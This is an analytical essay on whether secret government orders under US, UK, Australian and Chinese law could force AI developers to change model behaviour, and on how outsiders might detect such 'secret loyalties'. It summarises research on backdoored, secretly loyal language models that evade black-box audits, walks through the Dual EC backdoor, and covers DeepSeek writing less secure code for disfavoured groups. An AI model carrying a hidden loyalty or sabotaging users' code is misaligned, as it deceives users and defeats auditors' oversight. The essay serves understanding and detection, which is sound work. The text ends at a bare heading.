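A company can usually tell the public about a phone call from an official, but a gag order makes it illegal to reveal that a government order exists or what it requires. Several countries can give technology companies such secret orders. Lawmakers mostly designed these powers to help police and intelligence agencies get data, so whether they could force a change in an AI model depends on the exact wording of each law.

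No publicly known order has used these powers to make an AI developer change a model's behavior. That is weak evidence that none exists, because a company under a gag couldn't disclose one.

### What a national security letter reaches

The FBI uses national security letters to demand customer records from companies without first asking a court. A section of the U.S. Code, *Counterintelligence access to telephone toll and transactional records*, covers letters to communications providers. If a senior official certifies that the records are relevant to an investigation of terrorism or spying, the FBI can get a customer's name, address, length of service and billing records. It can't get the contents of messages this way, as the government's lawyers, Prelogar, Boynton and colleagues, told the Supreme Court in *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition*. The FBI could therefore use a letter to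 an AI company to learn who holds an account, but not what that person asked the chatbot. It can't use the letter to change the company's product.

The FBI can forbid a company to reveal a national security letter if an official certifies that disclosure may endanger national security or someone's safety, or may interfere with an investigation or diplomatic relations. The company may still tell its lawyers and the employees whose help it needs to comply, and it can challenge the letter and the ban in court.

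The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, cites an estimate that 97 percent of these letters carry a gag. It sued the FBI for records of how often the gags end. Between February 2016 and September 2017, the FBI reviewed 11,874 gags and lifted 760, or 6.4 percent. The FBI's procedures require a review only when an investigation reaches three years and when it closes, so a gag left in place at the closing review can last indefinitely.

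### Wiretap duties, Section 702 and the All Writs Act

Other American laws require more active help. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 makes telephone companies build networks that can isolate and hand over a customer's calls when the government has a court order or other lawful authority. The duty is public, although the individual wiretaps are secret. Under the U.S. Code's *Assistance capability requirements*, the act doesn't let law enforcement agencies require a specific design or prohibit a feature, and it exempts "information services", which probably include chatbots.

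Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows surveillance of foreigners abroad without a warrant, with what Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* (2026) calls "the compelled assistance of U.S. companies". According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence certified a surveillance program for up to a year. A special court that mostly works in secret reviewed the certification, and the government could then direct companies to help with particular targets.

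An AI company that stores conversations could have to hand over a foreign target's chats under such a directive, and perhaps adapt its systems to collect them. Making the chatbot draw the target out with extra questions would be a much larger step, and no public ruling shows whether "assistance" goes that far. The law clearly wouldn't cover an order to praise the president, because that wouldn't help to collect intelligence.

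Section 702 expired in June 2026, but existing directives remain in force until they run out. The Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* expected the program to outlast the statute because the court reportedly authorized another year of surveillance in March. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to revive the law through the annual defense bill. As of November 20, leading Democrats on intelligence were still pushing to renew it before the new Congress arrived, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). Renewal could also settle which companies the law covers. CyberScoop reports that critics think the current definition of a service provider, which Congress widened in 2024, could dramatically expand surveillance.

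The All Writs Act of 1789 comes closer to a power to change a product. It lets federal courts issue orders they need to carry out their other work. In February 2016, a judge in California used it to order Apple to help the FBI unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino. The phone belonged to the attacker's employer, San Bernardino County, which had agreed to the search. Apple would have had to write software for that one phone that stopped it from erasing its data after ten wrong passcodes and let the FBI enter guesses electronically without delays.

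Apple objected that Congress had never granted such a power, that the burden was unreasonable, and that forcing its engineers to write code violated the First Amendment. The FBI then got into the phone with outside help, and the government dropped the case in March, so no higher court ruled on it. In February, a judge in New York had refused a similar request in a separate case, partly because Congress had considered imposing such duties but had not done so.

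The California order was public, but courts can seal orders of this kind. In theory, a judge could order an AI company to run a special version of its model for one suspect. The company could raise the same objections Apple did, and its free speech argument might be stronger because the government would be dictating the chatbot's words as well as its code.

### British notices and Apple's encrypted backups

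Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets ministers issue two kinds of notice. A technical capability notice requires a company to maintain the ability to help with warrants, for example by removing encryption that it applied itself. A national security notice requires a telecommunications operator in the UK to take "such specified steps" as the minister considers necessary for national security. A senior judge serving as a Judicial Commissioner must first review the minister's conclusions that the notice is necessary and proportionate. Recipients may not reveal either kind of notice's existence or contents without the minister's permission, and the government can seek an injunction if they do.

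The dispute with Apple concerns a technical capability notice. Apple's Advanced Data Protection keeps the encryption keys for a user's online backups on the user's devices, so Apple can't read the backups even if a court orders it to. EFF (2025) dates the first notice to January 2025. The next month, Apple withdrew the feature in the UK instead of building a backdoor. British users could see that the feature was gone, but they learned the reason from newspapers because Apple couldn't confirm it.

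Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), the judges who heard the case at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, recount what happened next. The government wanted to keep even the existence of Apple's legal challenge secret, but the tribunal refused in April 2025. That August, the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. In October, the *Financial Times* reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September. The new order covered only UK users, according to *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026). The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026.

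The judges also quote a letter about the gag from two members of the US Congress. The letter says Britain allowed Apple to brief the US vice president and attorney general, but not to discuss the matter in more detail with Congress.

*UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tribunal officially confirmed on November 19, 2026, that the government had given Apple a notice. The details remain secret. The judges haven't decided whether the notice is lawful and expect to hear that question in the first half of 2027. The government responded that the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain its ability to help the police and intelligence agencies.

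#### Could a British notice reach a chatbot?

The government's *Notices regime code of practice (accessible)* (2025) defines telecommunications services broadly enough to include those that help people create, manage or store communications, such as web-based email and cloud storage. A chatbot that stores its conversations could arguably qualify, though no public decision has settled this.

If it does, a technical capability notice could require the company to be able to hand over a suspect's chats. It might also require an assistant on a phone to copy messages for the police under a warrant. But a minister could hardly use the notice to change an assistant's answer about a hospital scandal, because the notice's purpose must be to help carry out warrants and similar authorizations.

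A national security notice is less limited. The code's examples include routing a message along a more secure path, but also asking an operator to "refrain from doing something they might otherwise do". Read literally, that could include telling a chatbot's operator to stop it from discussing a subject. The Act forbids notices whose main purpose is something that needs a warrant, but changing a chatbot's answer doesn't need one, so that limit wouldn't apply. A Judicial Commissioner could still find the order disproportionate, and British courts are reluctant to read general words as overriding basic rights such as free speech. Nobody has publicly tested the power on an AI model.

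The company would have some chance to resist. The minister must consult it before giving either kind of notice. Afterwards, it can ask for a review by technical experts and a Judicial Commissioner, which can take up to 180 days. Until the review ends, it doesn't have to make the new changes, but it can't make other changes that reduce its ability to help with warrants. A notice lapses after two years unless the minister renews it or adds requirements.

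### Australia's assistance law and China's intelligence law

Australia's Assistance and Access Act of 2018 applies more easily to AI services. It covers any company that provides an electronic service with at least one user in Australia. The head of an intelligence or law enforcement agency can require a company to give help it can already provide. The attorney general, with the communications minister's approval, can require the company to build a new capability.

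The kinds of help listed in the law include modifying the characteristics of a service, which could cover changing a chatbot. The help must relate to serious crime or national security, and it must not create a "systemic weakness" that puts other users' security at risk. An agency can also ask a company to help conceal a covert operation, but that provision doesn't cover false or misleading statements. A chatbot that told a suspect nobody else could read the chat would probably go too far, but it is less clear whether one that merely failed to mention the police would.

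China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 is much shorter and vaguer. It requires organizations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep any secrets they learn about that work. It doesn't list what agencies may demand, and it doesn't require a court's approval. In 2018, lawyers at Zhong Lun, a firm hired by the equipment maker Huawei, argued that Chinese law didn't let the authorities force manufacturers to install backdoors. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that the wording mattered little because a company couldn't rely on the courts to protect it from the state.

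Clarke's point seems right for AI developers too. But the Chinese government hardly needs an intelligence law to influence a chatbot's political answers, because the content rules and the filing process already let it do that. The law matters more for hidden functions, such as writing insecure code for a foreign ministry.

### Which powers could change a model?

| Power | Who issues it | Who reviews it | What the recipient may say | Could it change a model's behavior? |
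|---|---|---|---|---|
| US national security letter | FBI | A court, if someone challenges it | If gagged, only approximate totals | No |
| US interception duty (1994) | Congress, as a standing duty | Courts | The duty is public, but individual wiretaps are secret | No |
| US Section 702 directive | Attorney general and director of national intelligence | A special court, each year and on a company's challenge | Approximate totals | Perhaps to collect a target's chats; untested |
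| US All Writs Act order | A federal judge | Higher courts | Anything, unless the court seals the order | Perhaps for one investigation; unsettled |
| UK technical capability notice | Home Secretary | Judicial Commissioner beforehand, tribunal afterwards | Nothing without permission | Perhaps to give access to data; untested for AI |
| UK national security notice | A senior minister | Judicial Commissioner beforehand, tribunal afterwards | Nothing without permission | Possibly, given the broad wording; untested |
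| Australian assistance notice | Agency head, or attorney general for a new capability | Courts, and an expert and a retired judge if the company asks them to assess a new capability | Totals for six-month periods | Probably, for an investigation; untested for AI |
| Chinese intelligence demand | Intelligence agencies | No independent court | Nothing that reveals intelligence secrets | Probably, in practice; no public case |

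In the democracies, these powers would more plausibly be used to make an assistant report on its user than to change its political opinions. A user might care more about the reporting, because an assistant that can read a person's email and files could reveal far more than a wiretap, without any change in its answers about the president.

### Products that governments secretly altered

Governments have secretly altered products that people trusted. In neither of the best-documented cases did they rely on a gagged order.

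Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to more than 120 governments. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought it in 1970 and had it rig the machines for many of its customers so that the agencies could read their messages. Most of the staff didn't know, including Hans Bühler, a salesman whom Iran arrested in 1992 and held for nine months. The German agency left in the 1990s, but the CIA stayed until 2018. *The Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF published the full story in 2020, using an internal CIA history.

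On the inclusive view, this is clearly a hidden loyalty, because the owners deliberately made a product serve two intelligence agencies and sold it to customers as secure. The case also shows that a company can keep such a secret for decades if only a few employees need to know it. A state that owned an AI developer wouldn't need to give it a legal order either.

#### How Dual EC could hide a backdoor

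Dual EC was a method for generating random numbers, which encryption software uses to make keys. The US National Security Agency (NSA) designed it, and the American standards agency NIST published it in 2006. The design was public and depended on two fixed points on a mathematical curve, P and Q, but NIST didn't explain how the NSA had chosen them.

The generator keeps a secret number, s. In each round, it multiplies Q by s and outputs most of the result's horizontal coordinate. It also multiplies P by s and uses the horizontal coordinate of that result as the next secret number. Suppose whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = dQ. That person can predict the generator's output as follows:

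1. Observe one output, which lacks only 16 bits of the full coordinate.
2. Try all 65,536 possible values of the missing bits to recover the point sQ.
3. Multiply that point by d. Since d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, the result gives the next secret number.
4. Use a later output to find out which guess was right, then predict all the numbers that follow.

Finding d from P and Q is practically impossible. Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out the possible backdoor in 2007. They couldn't tell whether the NSA had d, and nobody has publicly proved that it did. But documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 strongly suggested that the weakness was deliberate. Reuters then reported that the security company RSA had received $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products. NIST withdrew Dual EC in 2014.

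Publishing a design doesn't necessarily reveal whom it serves. Experts could inspect every step of Dual EC and still not know who had the key. The same could be true of a model with open weights and a hidden trigger.

Someone else can also take over a backdoor. In 2015, Juniper Networks found unauthorized code in its firewalls, which used Dual EC with Juniper's own Q instead of the standard one. Researchers established that an intruder had replaced Juniper's Q, presumably with one for which the intruder knew d. The intruder didn't have to design a backdoor because one was already there.

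### The order to suspend Fable 5

The US government's order about Anthropic's Fable 5 falls between an open rule and an order that the recipient is barred from revealing. On June 12, 2026, the government told Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer and announced the order the same day.

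Accounts differ on whether the order was in writing. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a "letter" that arrived at 5:21 p.m. and cited national security authorities but gave no specific details of the concern. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The accounts may differ because the government gave the evidence behind the order only verbally.

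Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. The company believed that the technique essentially amounted to asking Fable 5 to read code and fix its flaws, and that other public models could do the same. It argued that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process based on technical facts.

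Customers therefore knew that an order existed, what it required and why their access had ended. But they had only Anthropic's account of the government's reasons, and Anthropic had an interest in making the concern look minor. The order controlled who could use the models, not their output, so it didn't create a secret loyalty.

A slightly different order could have done so. Suppose the government had left the models online but secretly required Fable 5 to give worse cybersecurity advice to foreign companies. Those companies would still have had a working product and little reason to suspect that its advice was deliberately worse.

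### Does a gagged order create a secret loyalty?

The argument that it does has these steps:

1. A model has a secret loyalty if someone deliberately makes it advance a particular actor's interests without disclosing this to operators, auditors, users or others affected.
2. A developer that changes a model because a government orders it to makes the change deliberately.
3. The change advances the government's interests.
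4. The gag prevents the developer from telling users, independent auditors and others affected.
5. The statute behind the order tells these people only that the government has the power to give such orders.
6. Therefore the changed model has a secret loyalty to the government.

The conclusion follows from the premises on the inclusive view of loyalty, but usually not on the narrow view, which requires the model to use its own judgment. There are also objections to the premises.

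#### The statute is public

A defender of these powers can point out that the Investigatory Powers Act is public and expressly mentions removing encryption, so a careful reader could have predicted an order like Apple's. If disclosure is judged by predictability, the law disclosed a good deal.

But users deciding whether to store private files needed to know whether Apple could read them, not whether a minister might someday demand access. They were protected only because Apple withdrew the feature. If Apple had kept the feature's name and secretly weakened it, they couldn't have learned that from the statute. The objection is even weaker for a national security notice, because nobody could predict from the words "such specified steps" which subject a chatbot would stop discussing.

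#### A judge has approved the order

Judicial review makes it less likely that a minister will use the power for personal or party advantage. If a judge agrees that an order is necessary to prevent an attack, the change may serve the public more than the government. That is a good objection to the third premise, at least for orders with a clear protective purpose.

A Judicial Commissioner reviews the minister's conclusions, but this review doesn't make the order any less secret. The people who use the product take no part in it because they don't know about the case. A model could therefore be lawfully altered and still be secretly loyal.

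A later court case can reveal an order, as Apple's did, but Apple had the money and the will to sue. The tribunal also relied on the extensive leaks and public statements about the notice, and found that adversaries would learn nothing from confirmation that they couldn't already find elsewhere. The government would have had a stronger case for secrecy if less had already been public.

#### The order affects only a few people

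Suppose police get a warrant against someone planning a bombing, and an AI company has its assistant save that person's deleted chats. Every other user gets the ordinary assistant. Most people would accept this, as they accept wiretaps. On the inclusive view, the assistant is still secretly loyal to the police when it talks to the suspect, but its loyalty may be justified. The definition describes the assistant's behavior, but it doesn't settle whether the police were wrong to ask for it.

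This defense depends on how the company carries out the order. Computer Weekly reports that Apple's notice supports targeted interception rather than bulk surveillance. But a company that keeps the ability to read any customer's backups has weakened every customer's protection, no matter which backups the police later request.

An AI company can limit a change to one account on its own servers. If it trains the change into weights that others download, every copy contains it, and somebody else may learn to trigger it, much as the intruder took over Juniper's generator. An order to remove one scandal from a chatbot's answers is narrow in subject and changes the model only slightly, but it affects every user who asks about the scandal.

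### What transparency reports can reveal

Many technology companies publish transparency reports, which count the government demands they receive. Before 2014, American companies couldn't publish even the total number of national security demands they received. They can now, but only in broad ranges. According to Prelogar and colleagues, companies can use ranges of 1,000, 500, 250 or 100, but they can use the narrower ranges only if they combine more types of demand or report less often. In one of these formats, a company that received one national security letter and a company that received 400 both report "0–499".

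The government argues that exact numbers would show adversaries which services it watches. Twitter, now X, tried to publish more detail in 2014 and fought the restrictions in court for almost ten years. It lost, and in January 2024 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

In *An Empirical Analysis on the Use and Reporting of National Security Letters*, Bellon, Haller and colleagues (2024) combined government statistics, company reports and letters that companies had published after their gags ended. The sources were broadly consistent, and they concluded that current reporting is a viable safeguard against excessive use of the letters. They also noted that the data was scattered across formats that took a lot of manual work to combine, and that company reports are voluntary. EFF found that most companies the FBI had released from a gag didn't publish their letters.

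Counting government orders works reasonably well for records demands, because a sudden rise suggests that the government is collecting more, but it works badly for changes to a model. One order could affect millions of users, and if the count were reported as a range starting at zero, readers couldn't tell whether that order existed. The American formats also have no category for an order to change a product, so a company couldn't use them to report one.

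### Warrant canaries

A warrant canary is a statement that a company publishes regularly to say it has not received a certain kind of secret order. If such an order arrives, the company stops publishing the statement, and readers can infer that it may have received one. The name comes from the canaries miners used to detect poisonous gas.

The idea rests on the legal theory that a government may forbid a company to reveal an order but can't force it to keep publishing a false statement. This is most plausible in the United States, where the First Amendment limits compelled speech, but the courts haven't settled it. In Britain, a judge might well rule that removing the statement reveals that a notice exists. Australia's 2015 law on access to journalists' data closes the loophole for one kind of warrant by forbidding people to disclose either that a warrant exists or that it doesn't.

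Warrant canaries are also hard to interpret. In 2013, Apple said that it had never received an order under one section of the Patriot Act. When later reports omitted the sentence, some readers suspected that Apple had received an order. But the government had changed its reporting rules in the meantime, and Apple's lawyers may simply have rewritten the text. Reddit removed a similar statement from its report in 2016. Its chief executive said he had been advised not to comment either way, which made an order seem likely without confirming it.

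An AI developer could publish a much more specific statement, "No government has secretly required us to change how any of our models behaves," and repeat it for each model and each new version. If the statement disappeared, testers would at least know which version to compare with the one before. They wouldn't know which country had given the order or what it had changed, and they couldn't learn of a second order the same way because the statement would already be gone.

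The statement would also be only as reliable as the signer's knowledge. A gag can restrict who learns of an order inside a company as well as outside it. If a minister allowed only two engineers and a lawyer to know about a change, the chief executive could sign the statement every month believing it was true.

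## Whether outsiders can detect and attribute a state's influence

When a gag order stops a company from talking, outsiders have to work from the model itself. They may detect that it favors a government and still not know whether anyone intended it to, which is the question of attribution.

### Looking for a loyalty that nobody has described

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Alfie Lamerton and Fabien Roger measured how well auditors can find a hidden loyalty by questioning a model. They used versions of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, that were secretly loyal to one politician. If a user held extreme views that could benefit the politician, the models encouraged the user to act on them. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants. The loyalty appeared in about 70 percent of conversations with such users, and in at most 1 of 100 similar conversations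 about other politicians.

The auditors tried five methods. They questioned the model directly, supplied the first words of its answer, supplied the first words of its private planning, had it continue plain text outside the chat format, and let it write the user's messages as well as its own. Each method produced 30 answers per model at each level of knowledge:

| What the auditor knew | Answers that revealed the loyalty |
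|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| Also what kind of conversation activates this one | 0% |
| The politician, but not the kind of conversation | 0 to 17%, depending on the method and model |

A method that works up to 10 percent of the time could still fail 30 times in a row, so zero successes in 30 attempts is weaker evidence than it looks. But Lamerton and Roger also ran Petri, a tool that has one AI model hold whole conversations with another, and it couldn't reliably tell the loyal models from ordinary ones at these levels either.

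When Petri's instructions named both the politician and the kind of conversation, the loyalty appeared in 40 to 50 percent of its conversations. But the smallest Qwen model gave loyal-looking answers in 70 percent of them without having any loyalty, so an auditor with no ordinary copy for comparison could have wrongly concluded that a model was loyal. Substituting other politicians' names helped distinguish real loyalty from false positives. With the five simpler methods, the 7-billion-parameter model gave loyal answers 18 percent of the time for the politician it was loyal to and 4 to 8 percent for four others.

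*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI investigator on 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. The investigator could make ten guesses about each model. Its guesses included the right behavior 35.5 percent of the time with ordinary chat and 58 percent with the best additional tool. On the models hardest to audit, it averaged 22 percent across all tools. Some of the behaviors, such as constant flattery, show up in almost any conversation, but a political loyalty may not.

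Sheshadri and colleagues also tried to make the models more honest by adjusting their internal activity. The adjusted models often confessed to faults they didn't have. A model's confession is therefore weak evidence, which is another reason to be careful about treating the rules Qwen3 listed for discussing China as evidence.

### How many questions it takes

Suppose a behavior appears on 1 prompt in 10,000, and a tester sends prompts at random. The chance that a single prompt misses it is 0.9999, so the chance that n prompts all miss it is 0.9999 multiplied by itself n times. For a 95 percent chance of seeing the behavior at least once, the tester needs

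0.9999^n = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956.

A tester would need to send about 30,000 random prompts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a behavior that occurs on 1 in 10,000 prompts. This estimate is 3 divided by the behavior's frequency. If the tester sent only 145 random prompts, the number of questions in Pan and Xu's study, the chance would be 1.4 percent.

Even 30,000 prompts may not be enough, because the tester also has to recognize the behavior. That many prompts produce three affected answers on average, but an automated judge that wrongly flags 1 normal answer in 1,000 will raise about 30 false alarms. If the judge also misses half of the real cases, the tester needs about 60,000 prompts to catch an average of three.

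Well-chosen questions can reveal a state's influence quickly. If a model gives the official account half the time when someone asks about a certain protest, five questions about that protest have a 97 percent chance of revealing it. However, the auditor has to know which protest to ask about. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing every plausible combination of beneficiary and trigger, but the number of conversations grows quickly. With 50 beneficiaries, 100 triggers and 20 conversations for each combination, an auditor would need 100,000 conversations.

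People looking for a state's influence have a head start because they can begin with the government of the developer's country and the subjects it is known to censor. That works for a subject like Tiananmen, but it wouldn't reveal a secret order about a minister's scandal that no newspaper has reported.

### Why broad political bias is easier to find

Outsiders can quickly spot a model that slants its answers on many subjects. For *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), a researcher at the Slovak think tank CEIAS asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about 37 countries and territories. When asked how Australia views the current international order, Kimi K2.5 wrote one sentence about Australia and then described China's peaceful development under the Communist Party.

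On the ten most affected topics, Chinese government messages displaced much of the answer 24 percent of the time in English and 59 percent in Mandarin. At those rates, 11 questions in English or 4 in Mandarin would be enough for a 95 percent chance of seeing this at least once. Because the questions differed only in the country they named, the test could also show that the trigger was the topic, such as human rights or political opposition, and that the country's relations with China made little difference.

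The test doesn't establish where the behavior came from. CEIAS reached the models through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to hosting companies, some of which may add their own instructions. The researcher asked each question once per language and had Claude score the answers.

### What comparing models adds

A single model's answers don't show what an ordinary answer would look like, so Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, measure how far a model departs from models made by other companies. For each question, a judge scores every answer for signs such as evasiveness and slanted framing. The researchers subtract the other models' median score from the tested model's score, then check whether the differences across all the questions are larger than chance would produce.

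On 100 questions about subjects sensitive in China, DeepSeek-R1 stood out when accessed through DeepSeek's own service, but not when accessed through a copy hosted by Amazon. This suggests that much of the difference came from the service. *R1dacted* seems to conflict with this because it found R1's stock answers in downloaded copies, but that study had kept only questions that R1 censored. Both findings could be true if R1's weights censor those questions and DeepSeek's service restricts many more.

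The method's results depend on which models the tester uses for comparison. If the comparison models all share a slant, a model without it will look like the outlier. Arbabi and Kerschbaum say that they detect relative differences and don't determine whether anyone intended them.

A comparison can also separate political censorship from general caution. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tests whether 19 models will help with propaganda campaigns. A model might refuse because a request is harmful or because it avoids politics altogether, so the test includes 50 factually grounded claims critical of China. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96 percent of harmless requests but only 18 percent of those about China. For ten of the models, compliance fell by less than 10 percentage points.

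With open weights, researchers can also compare models' internal activity. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, looked for patterns in one model that have no direct counterpart in another. In Qwen3-8B they found one connected with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Strengthening it made the model produce propaganda about Tiananmen Square, and weakening it made the model stop refusing and answer more truthfully. Meta's Llama 3.1 had a pattern for American exceptionalism, which a tester who suspected only Chinese models would not have looked for. Neither finding shows whether a company trained the pattern in on purpose or the model picked it up from its data, and Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about that.

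Other methods that use a model's internals are improving quickly. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes how retraining a small part of a model on a fixed set of examples can bring out hidden behaviors, even if the tester doesn't know the trigger, though so far this has worked in controlled settings. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) built detectors that read a model's internal activity and can distinguish a lie from an identically worded honest denial. These detectors flag statements the model treats as false, so they may miss propaganda the model has learned as fact.

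### A state's account without an order

American models provide the best evidence that a model can favor a government without anyone ordering it to. Waight and colleagues, who traced scripted Chinese news into training data, also asked commercial American models the same political questions in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favorable to China's government 75 percent of the time. For questions that weren't about China, they chose it about half the time, as they would by guessing. Using an AI judge, the researchers found the same tendency in three other models, with the Chinese-language answer judged more favorable 84 percent of the time for GPT-4o and 88 percent for Claude Opus. The tendency also appeared with real users' questions.

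A further comparison covered 37 countries, each home to most of the speakers of one language. The less press freedom a country had, the more the models tended to favor its government when answering in its language instead of English. This is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom also differ from the rest in many ways.

The experiment with Llama 2 provides the causal link. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China was a democracy, not an autocracy. The original model and a copy trained on ordinary Chinese web pages both answered that it was an autocracy. Waight and colleagues accept that the result of each of their six studies has other possible explanations, but argue that state control of the media best explains all six. That seems right. There is no evidence that Beijing gave any order to OpenAI or Anthropic.

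Officials did intend something when they scripted those articles. They wanted to persuade newspaper readers, and the effect on foreign chatbots years later was probably a side effect. A sentence from a Chinese model that matches the official line could have the same origin, so the match alone doesn't prove that a ministry asked for it. (Training data probably can't explain everything, as Pan and Xu's comparison of languages suggested.)

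Models can also pick up caution about a government. Osmonbekov (2026), in *'Multi-part case study on China's media'*, describes a test by Meta's Oversight Board, which sent ten American and Chinese models requests from Australia for political criticism. The models refused 34 percent of requests about five countries with strict speech laws, such as Saudi Arabia and Thailand, and 14 percent about five freer ones. Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused most requests for protest flyers about Thailand's king. In its reasoning, it usually cited the country's criminal restrictions or its laws against insulting the monarchy. The king benefits, but it is much easier to believe that the model absorbed those laws from its training text than that the Thai government has an arrangement with Google.

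### DeepSeek's insecure code for Tibet

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, describes a harder case. Researchers gave DeepSeek-R1 50 programming tasks and varied who the code was for. They ran the downloaded weights, so DeepSeek's service filters can't explain the results. When the prompt didn't say who the code was for, 19 percent of the answers had serious security flaws. When the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2 percent did. Mentioning Uyghurs or the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong also made the code significantly less secure. These details shouldn't have mattered, because they have nothing to do with how to write secure code.

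The headline increase of "almost 50%" is an uncertain estimate of the effect. CrowdStrike tested 121 versions of the instructions, with 250 answers each. About six of that many comparisons would look significant by chance at the usual 5 percent level, so the pattern across several sensitive groups is more convincing than any one figure. The comparison for Tibet may also exaggerate the effect. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* quotes a Washington Post report that 22.8 percent of R1's programs for industrial control systems had flaws when the instructions named no place. If that figure comes from the same tests, mentioning Tibet added only about 4 percentage points.

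#### The deliberate explanation

DeepSeek could have trained R1 to sabotage groups that Beijing dislikes. The Chinese government would have an obvious use for insecure software in Tibetan or Uyghur organizations. R1 refused 45 percent of the requests for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning a full answer in its reasoning and noting that the group was sensitive, so DeepSeek probably trained it to treat Falun Gong differently. In another test, the website R1 built for a Uyghur community looked finished, but anyone could open its administration page. The researchers got severe flaws every time they repeated this request, and much milder ones when they asked for a football fan site.

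#### The innocent explanations

The training data might contain worse code from projects connected with Tibet, or R1 might have learned from political training that certain names are bad and responded to them with bad work in general. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for this kind of spillover, in which training on one narrow subject changes a model's behavior on others. CrowdStrike considers this explanation plausible and thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained R1 to write insecure code, but says it doesn't have enough information to determine the cause. Lawfare also discusses the finding as a case of emergent misalignment.

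Some details suggest that the flaws weren't deliberate sabotage. R1 did worst for the Islamic State, with flaws in 42.1 percent of control-system programs, which suggests a general response to groups described as dangerous. One of its programs for a Tibetan financial institution wasn't valid code. A saboteur would want the program to run, because a customer will throw away one that doesn't.

Emergent misalignment is the likelier explanation, though the evidence is far from conclusive. The Washington think tank FDD (2025) nevertheless linked the finding to "adversarial influence and cyber espionage". Espionage requires someone who planned to use the flaws, and the tests provide no evidence of such a person.

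Researchers could narrow this down by writing prompts that name separatist regions and banned groups China has no dispute with, and checking whether R1's code gets worse for them too. They could also run the same tasks on R1-Zero, which went through less political training. If DeepSeek has known about the problem since CrowdStrike published it and chooses to keep it, an accidental origin would matter less, because deliberately keeping a tendency can also create a loyalty.

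A Tibetan bank that knows DeepSeek's model writes worse code for it has enough reason to pick another model, even without knowing why the code is worse. Accusing DeepSeek of sabotage requires much more evidence, including evidence that the company did it deliberately.

### What could prove intention

Proving that a state deliberately shaped a model requires a chain of evidence. Someone has to show that an official asked for the behavior, that the company changed the model in response, and that this change produced the behavior. A leaked order doesn't prove that anyone carried it out, and a suspicious change in the training data may have had another purpose. The main kinds of evidence fill different gaps:

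| Evidence | What it could establish | Main weakness | Would a gag order block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked order or message | An official asked for the behavior | It may be fake, or the company may have ignored it | It makes leaking a crime but can't guarantee silence |
| Weights | The behavior is in the model itself | They contain no record of anyone's motive | No, if the public can already download them |
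| Training records | Which data, instructions or scoring rules caused the behavior | The company keeps them and could leave things out | Yes, for anything that would reveal the order |
| Sworn statement | What a named person knew and intended | The person may lie or may not know | Yes, if a truthful answer would reveal the order |
| Independent audit | Whether the model, the records and the company's account agree | It depends on what the company lets the auditor see | Partly, because the auditor could still test the model |

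Training records would usually be the most useful evidence. Written instructions for the people who score answers to mark down criticism of a minister would show what the company wanted. If an earlier version of the model lacks the behavior and a later one has it, the records can show what changed in between. Outsiders would still need the company's correspondence to determine whether the idea came from the minister.

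Training records can also reveal a loyalty that questioning misses. Lamerton and Roger had an AI model read random samples of 100 training conversations and rate how worrying each one was. When 12.5 percent of the training data was meant to create the loyalty, five of the seven worst-rated conversations came from that portion. When the share was about 3 percent, one of the three worst-rated conversations did. These numbers are tiny, but even one such conversation gives an investigator a place to start. The method would work less well on data without visible propaganda, such as the data in the Phantom Transfer experiment.

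Sworn statements are most valuable when they come from the people who did the work. Questions under oath should be specific, such as whether anyone received a request about a named subject, who sent it, and what the recipient did next. Even good records may not establish the cause, as the plaintiffs in *Murthy* found.

#### Who should do the audit

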